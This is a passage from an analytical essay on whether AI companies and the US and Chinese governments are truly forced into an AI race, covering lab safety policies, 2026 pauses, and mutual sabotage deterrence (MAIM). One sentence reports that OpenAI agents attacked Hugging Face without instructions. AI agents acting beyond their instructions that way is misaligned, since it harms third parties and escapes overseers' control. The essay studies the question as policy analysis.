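The formulas also give a different result if one country is well ahead. Suppose losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good. Two evenly matched countries would then be in an assurance game, and each could truthfully say that it was racing because the other was. If one of them instead had an 88 per cent chance of winning when both paused, it would do best by pausing whatever the other did, since it would probably win anyway and would have little reason to accept the extra danger. The country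 that is behind would do best by racing even when the leader pauses. It may well fear the leader's strength, but it could not truthfully say that it was racing because the leader was.

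## What AI laboratories and governments say forces them to race

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind, one of the leading AI laboratories, the year before. In December 2015 Altman, Musk and several others founded OpenAI.

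Altman named Google as a rival, but he did not claim that it had forced him to act. Google had asked nothing of him, and he could have gone on investing in start-ups. Google could not have named OpenAI as a rival at the time, because OpenAI did not yet exist. It had more reason to do so after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red", and a few months later Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, put a chatbot into its search engine. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told an interviewer that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", meaning Google.

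Rivals seldom talk like this. Nadella apparently wanted Google to respond, whereas B did not want A to build more missiles. But he threatened Google only with the loss of customers, which on a moralized account is ordinary competition.

### Anthropic's reasons for building

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. The company has argued for years that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be among the leaders. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave fuller reasons in two essays in the autumn of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. He also says that commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom". Quartz reports that in an essay in January 2026 he had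 called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap".

Amodei blames the race on authoritarian states, competing companies and money. The pressure from money doesn't come only from rivals, because a company whose investors expect a return would feel some of it even if nobody else were building AI.

One can ask of Anthropic, as of any government, whether it would stop if its rivals did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that AI will do a great deal of good, and he believes that people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. The last two reasons would still hold if every rival stopped. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would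 favour an indefinite pause that included everyone, and presumes that he would not.

If that presumption is right, Anthropic's rivals do not explain why it builds AI, though they may explain how fast it does so. OpenAI seems to be in a similar position. In a statement published on 30 November 2026, it called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The benefits the statement lists are mostly scientific discoveries, new businesses and medical treatments, which people would want even if there were only one AI company. So when either company says that competition leaves it no choice, the claim is more plausible about next month's training run than about building AI at all.

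### Promises that depend on competitors

Some companies' safety policies depend partly on what their competitors do. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy on dangerous capabilities, in April 2025. The revised policy allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

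Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. The third version, from February 2026, no longer commits the company to pause when it lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

Each policy contains an excuse given in advance, without accusing anyone of coercion, but the two excuses would work differently if every company adopted them. If all companies started with good safeguards and had OpenAI's clause, none could invoke it until some company had dropped its safeguards for another reason. The clause could therefore spread carelessness but not start it. If they all instead promised to pause only when they had a significant lead, no company in a close race would be bound to pause, even if none had lowered its safeguards.

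Anthropic also once promised to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, says this pledge "never has to be kept", because at least one rival will always refuse. The worry is fair for any offer that gives the least willing company a veto. A promise to match the two or three closest competitors would be easier to accept and to test.

States such as A and B have no authority above them, but OpenAI and Anthropic both operate under American law, so Congress could bind them both. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei thinks only a law can make the whole industry comply. A company that asks for such a law has a better claim to be acting under pressure than one that opposes rules that would bind its competitors too. Critics suspect another motive. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of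 an AI video company, argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that if rules apply only to laboratories rich enough to hire large legal teams, those laboratories will write the rules and shut out everyone else. Even if he is right about the effect, the law would take some pressure off the companies it covers. It would not bind Chinese companies, though, and China is the rival that American companies and officials cite most in public.

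### What the two governments say about each other

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects several American examples. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President J. D. Vance said that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and warned that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance. The next month, OpenAI told the American government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. Google wrote that government policy would determine the outcome of a global competition. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state laws regulating AI. Supporters said the country needed the ban to avoid losing to China, but it did not become law.

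The language was much the same a year later. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of speeding up American innovation and slowing "geopolitical rivals". It also quotes President Trump, who said in September 2026 that whoever wins AI wins, and that the United States was leading China and everyone else.

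China's government has made some of the same claims. Its 2017 AI plan called AI a new focus of international competition, noted that the major developed countries had made it a national strategy, and aimed to make China a world leader in it by 2030. Since 2022, when the United States began to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, Chinese officials have mostly complained that the United States is trying to contain their country. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that after Amodei called for a slowdown, the state-run *Global Times* described the idea as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly.

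The Chinese complaint about chips is more specific than the American complaint about China. Export controls took away Chinese companies' option to buy the best American chips, and China can reasonably say that this caused it to spend more on making its own. But the United States didn't want China to build a chip industry, so the controls, like B's missiles, came with no demand for the response they produced.

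It is also doubtful that China and the United States are in the same race. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, as saying that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which Rendall and colleagues compare to groups in earlier rivalries that had privileged information, stood to gain from competition, and exaggerated the foreign threat.

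If they are right, the American claim that China forces it to race resembles the earlier fear of a missile gap, except that Khrushchev's boasts helped create that fear and China would have done much less to create this one. An American company that exaggerated China's plans and then said China forced it to hurry would be citing pressure it had largely made up.

The evidence is mixed. China did set itself a date, and governments can hide their most ambitious programmes. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an October 2025 NBC report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. They also note that the United States has not raced consistently, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls. They worry mainly that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if enough Americans insist that it is.

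Abiri's objection would hold even if China were racing as fast as it could. He calls the American argument the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win. He replies that moving faster gains a country very little, because AI capabilities spread so quickly. By the figures he cites, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months. A threat can excuse giving something up only if giving it up helps to avert the threat. If the lead disappears within months either way, a government that scraps its safety rules gains no security by doing so, and therefore has not been forced to trade safety for security.

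### The claim that someone worse would lead

Altman's remark about Google and Amodei's about authoritarian states are lesser-evil claims rather than claims to have been forced. Each man concedes that building AI is dangerous, but says that if he stopped, someone worse would lead and the danger would be greater. This may be a good reason to build even if nobody coerced him.

Examples from philosophers who discuss "moral coercion" show why. A villain who wants a woman dead sends a runaway trolley towards five people, expecting a bystander to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill the woman. The bystander diverts it to save the five, so the villain has used the bystander's conscience to get what he wants. In a second version, the villain wants to kill the five and does not know that anyone can divert the trolley. In a third, there is no villain, and the wind blew the trolley down the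 hill. The bystander faces the same choice between one death and five in all three versions, but somebody coerces her only in the first.

Some philosophers conclude that coercion makes no difference to what the bystander may do, so if she may divert the trolley in one version, she may do so in all three. Others disagree, including Saba Bazargan-Forward, who holds that the bystander needs a stronger justification when a villain has planned the death, because she would be helping to carry out an intentional killing.

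Applying this to AI companies is an inference, but the first version fits them least well. Nobody arranged the choice to get these companies to build AI. Google did not want Altman to start a competitor, and China's government would presumably be pleased if Anthropic stopped. The companies therefore gain nothing by calling themselves coerced. If coercion makes no difference, their lesser-evil claim is just as strong without it. On Bazargan-Forward's view, the claim is slightly stronger without coercion, because the companies are not serving anyone else's plan.

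The companies do need their situation to resemble the bystander's in other ways. She faces only one trolley, and diverting it saves the five. A company that builds powerful AI doesn't prevent its rivals from building theirs, so it may only be sending a second trolley. Amodei answers that Anthropic can change how the others behave. He calls this a "race to the top" and says that it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. In his example, he asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says that after a few recruits have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

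He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". According to thezvi, Anthropic draws others into the race to superintelligence as well as the race to the top, and the top it has reached is far too low. Whether Anthropic is the lesser evil depends on which of these effects is larger. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy, but nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without it.

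Two rivals can both be right that the other forced them to race, but lesser-evil claims cannot both be true. If the world would be worse off with A in the lead than with B, then it would not also be worse off with B in the lead than with A. OpenAI's founders made a lesser-evil judgment about Google, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI partly because they disagreed about safety. Musk also fell out with OpenAI and started xAI in 2023. Each group could be right that some other developer would be more dangerous, but they cannot all be the safest. Each new company also gives later founders another rival to worry about.

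Governments can avoid this contradiction by claiming only that a rival's dominance would be worse for their own citizens. The American and Chinese governments might both be right about that. But then neither has given a reason to race that should persuade a Brazilian, who would have to live with the risks from both.

### How equal the rivals are

The race among American companies is roughly symmetrical, at least in what their systems can do. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If one laboratory says a competitor's new model forces it to race, the competitor can probably say the same about that laboratory before the year is out. These companies can also raise large sums. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 brought in $81.3 billion, according to UA.News, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier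 Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that xAI raised $20 billion in a single funding round.

The United States and China are less alike. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, while Alberto and thezvi think China is further behind. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, says that China has less computing power and might not be able to compete even with the same models. He also treats China as a fairly unified actor, whereas private companies make many of the important decisions in the United States. Abiri reports a small gap in test scores, which is compatible with these differences because a country can copy a model's performance within months and still lack the chips to run it for everyone who wants it.

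A leader that says its follower is forcing it to race must believe that its lead is small or easily lost. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a country far enough ahead would do best to pause regardless of what its rival did. Amodei comes close to saying that the United States is far enough ahead for at least a short pause. He argues in his September essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. If so, competition with China doesn't justify refusing to slow down a little.

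That argument may reassure Americans, but it gives China little reason to join. A proposal to slow down together while the United States keeps its lead and its export controls looks much like a freeze offered by the side with more missiles. The *Global Times* had an obvious interest in describing it that way, but the description was reasonable. Amodei could answer that the United States can risk the first step because it leads, and that someone has to go first.

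### Restraint and its answers in 2026

Several companies slowed some of their work in 2026, and there is now a short record of what their rivals did next. The dates below for Anthropic's releases come from Tech Trenches, and those for Google's come from Freedom Bunker. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's pause.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
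|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic holds back its model Mythos |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his first essay |
| September | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Mid-October to 18 November | Google releases four Gemini 4 models |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces that it has delayed its next training run, and OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence |

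The first essay proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed to only the first by itself, promising to let outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, and the third was for democratic governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian ones.

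Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman quickly agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would take the first step too, by admitting evaluators. Musk also supported the essay, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. By October Anthropic had arranged for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, to assess its models and practices, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. But thezvi says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given its evaluators everything an employee could see, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

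This is reasonable evidence that one company will match another's restraint when matching requires little sacrifice and everyone can see whether it has happened. The evidence is harder to interpret when restraint requires more sacrifice. OpenAI says that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories follow comparable standards. Anthropic and Google both released new models within weeks, but the timing alone does not show that they took advantage of the pause.

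The timing does not support that conclusion. Companies spend months training and testing a model, so a release in October mostly reflects decisions made before September. A company can also release finished models while holding back the next one, as Anthropic did in November. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether Google responded to OpenAI's pause, because they would need to know whether Google changed the date or size of a training run.

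Outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's delay. Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model, the longest and most expensive stage of building one, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would use the time for alignment and protecting the model from theft. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. It concedes that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

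The effective delay may be shorter than six weeks, because UA.News reports that smaller research projects continued and will make up for some of the lost time. Amodei still called six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. Six weeks would use up between about a ninth and a quarter of the lead over China, by his own estimate of that lead.

Anthropic also said that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Amodei wants Congress to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach dangerous capabilities, in which case six 14-day waits would postpone them by twelve weeks.

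It is unclear whether any of this was a response to a rival. Anthropic's delay came after OpenAI's pause, but Amodei attributed it to the needs of the next model. OpenAI published its own proposals a few hours after his second essay, surely too soon to have written them in reply. Both companies were also worried about the same events, so they may have acted without copying each other. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without instructions to do so, and both companies' systems were helping to build their successors.

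A few months of pauses cannot show whether restraint spreads or rivals exploit it, but they do count against the strongest version of the companies' plea, that competition leaves them no choice. OpenAI paused without any promise from its competitors, and Anthropic held Mythos back for about four months, which Amodei thinks significantly reduced its lead. Pausing put both companies at a competitive disadvantage, but they could still choose to do it. Competition might rule out a two-year pause, which no leading company has tried.

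It should become easier to see which companies are slowing down. OpenAI says it will regularly publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, although the figures are commercially sensitive. If other companies published comparable figures, each could track the others' pace without relying on their announcements. They would still have to trust each other's figures, unless evaluators inside the companies were free to confirm or dispute them.

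The two governments have given much less evidence. Trump rejected the slowdown. In his second essay, Amodei welcomes the hotline that the White House set up with China in September for reporting AI incidents, and the White House's encouragement of further cooperation. A hotline can keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but it doesn't commit either side to slow development. So far neither government has shown restraint that the other could reciprocate.

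### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some strategists expect governments to restrain each other through sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a great power would see a rival's attempt to build superintelligence alone as a threat to its survival, and would sabotage the attempt. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They thought MAIM was already the default and that governments should make it more stable.

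The prospect of sabotage comes closer to coercion than anything else in the AI race, because the demand is clear. Each government wants the other not to build superintelligence alone, and would respond with sabotage if it did. If either holds back partly for fear of sabotage, nearly all of Nozick's conditions are met. The demand is also partly compellent, because American companies are already building and would have to change course.

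Delaney breaks the argument into three claims, each of which depends on the ones before it. For simplicity, he supposes the United States is ahead and China makes the threat, though he thinks Russia might have more reason to make it, since it cannot otherwise compete.

| Claim | A leading reason for doubt | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | Even superintelligence might not overcome China's nuclear deterrent | about 70 per cent |
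| China therefore delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage | China may fear retaliation, or expect to catch up | about 60 per cent |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | It may think that China is bluffing, or may move its work to protected sites | about 60 per cent |

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25 per cent. They are one researcher's guesses, but they show how an argument with three fairly likely steps can have an unlikely conclusion.

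Critics mainly doubt that the threat could be clear enough. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but no single moment turns an AI project into a danger to other countries. The United States could add chips and enlarge its training runs a little at a time, so that no step seemed worth a war. Delaney answers that vague threats can work too. NATO has never said exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before an ally shot it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would shoot. China could also show where its limits lay by starting with small cyberattacks. Still, a government can comply with a threat only if it has some idea what it must not do, and an American president might cross China's line before learning where it was.

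Escalation is the other great difficulty. Delaney's list of possible attacks begins with cyberattacks on training runs, then moves to bribing criminals to cut cables, murdering researchers, and firing missiles at data centres. It ends with nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would destroy electronics across the country. The mildest attacks may not cause a six-month delay, and the harshest could start a nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, especially while many leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. They add that leaders might think differently if they could see a rival's systems rapidly improving themselves, and that the United States did risk nuclear war over Cuba. In a 2025 essay with Peter Wildeford, Delaney himself called mutual sabotage unlikely to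 work.

The threat would be more credible if China accepted the same limit. A China that sabotaged American laboratories while expanding its own would just be trying to win the race, and the United States would probably retaliate. Delaney thinks that if China were frightened enough to attack, it would also be willing to restrain its own AI in return. MAIM would then be an offer to stop if the other side did too, with sabotage as the penalty for refusing. Each side would need a way to check that the other was complying, or it would be tempted to break the limit first.

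China's threat to attack American data centres would not clearly be wrongful. Such an attack would ordinarily be illegal, so on a moralized account China would seem to be the coercer. But on the argument's assumptions, American superintelligence would leave China's survival to American goodwill. Washington could promise not to use its advantage, but Delaney doubts that anything could hold it to the promise once it was strong enough to ignore everyone else. A Chinese official could therefore say that the United States had made the first threat merely by building superintelligence, much as Kant thought a neighbour's menacing growth could wrong a weaker state before the neighbour did anything.

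Supporters of MAIM also have to leave their own country exposed. Delaney suggests that they should want data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and security below the highest level, so that rivals can monitor the work and cyberattacks can still succeed. The superpowers similarly agreed in a 1972 treaty to leave their cities largely undefended. Limiting security also conflicts with what careful companies are doing. Anthropic delayed its next model partly to make it much harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Better security keeps a dangerous model away from thieves, but it may also make a rival government less confident that it could stop the project without using missiles.

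Even someone who thought MAIM would work might not want it. Delaney says the choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely people are to make superintelligence safe without a long delay, and how one values a future the United States shares with China against one it dominates. People in other countries would bear much of the risk in any of these cases and might weigh them differently.

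If the United States did give way, it might not admit it. Delaney suggests that an American government could say it was slowing down because of its own worries about safety. It would have a better claim to have been coerced than any company or government that now says it is forced to race, but it would also have a strong political reason never to make that claim.
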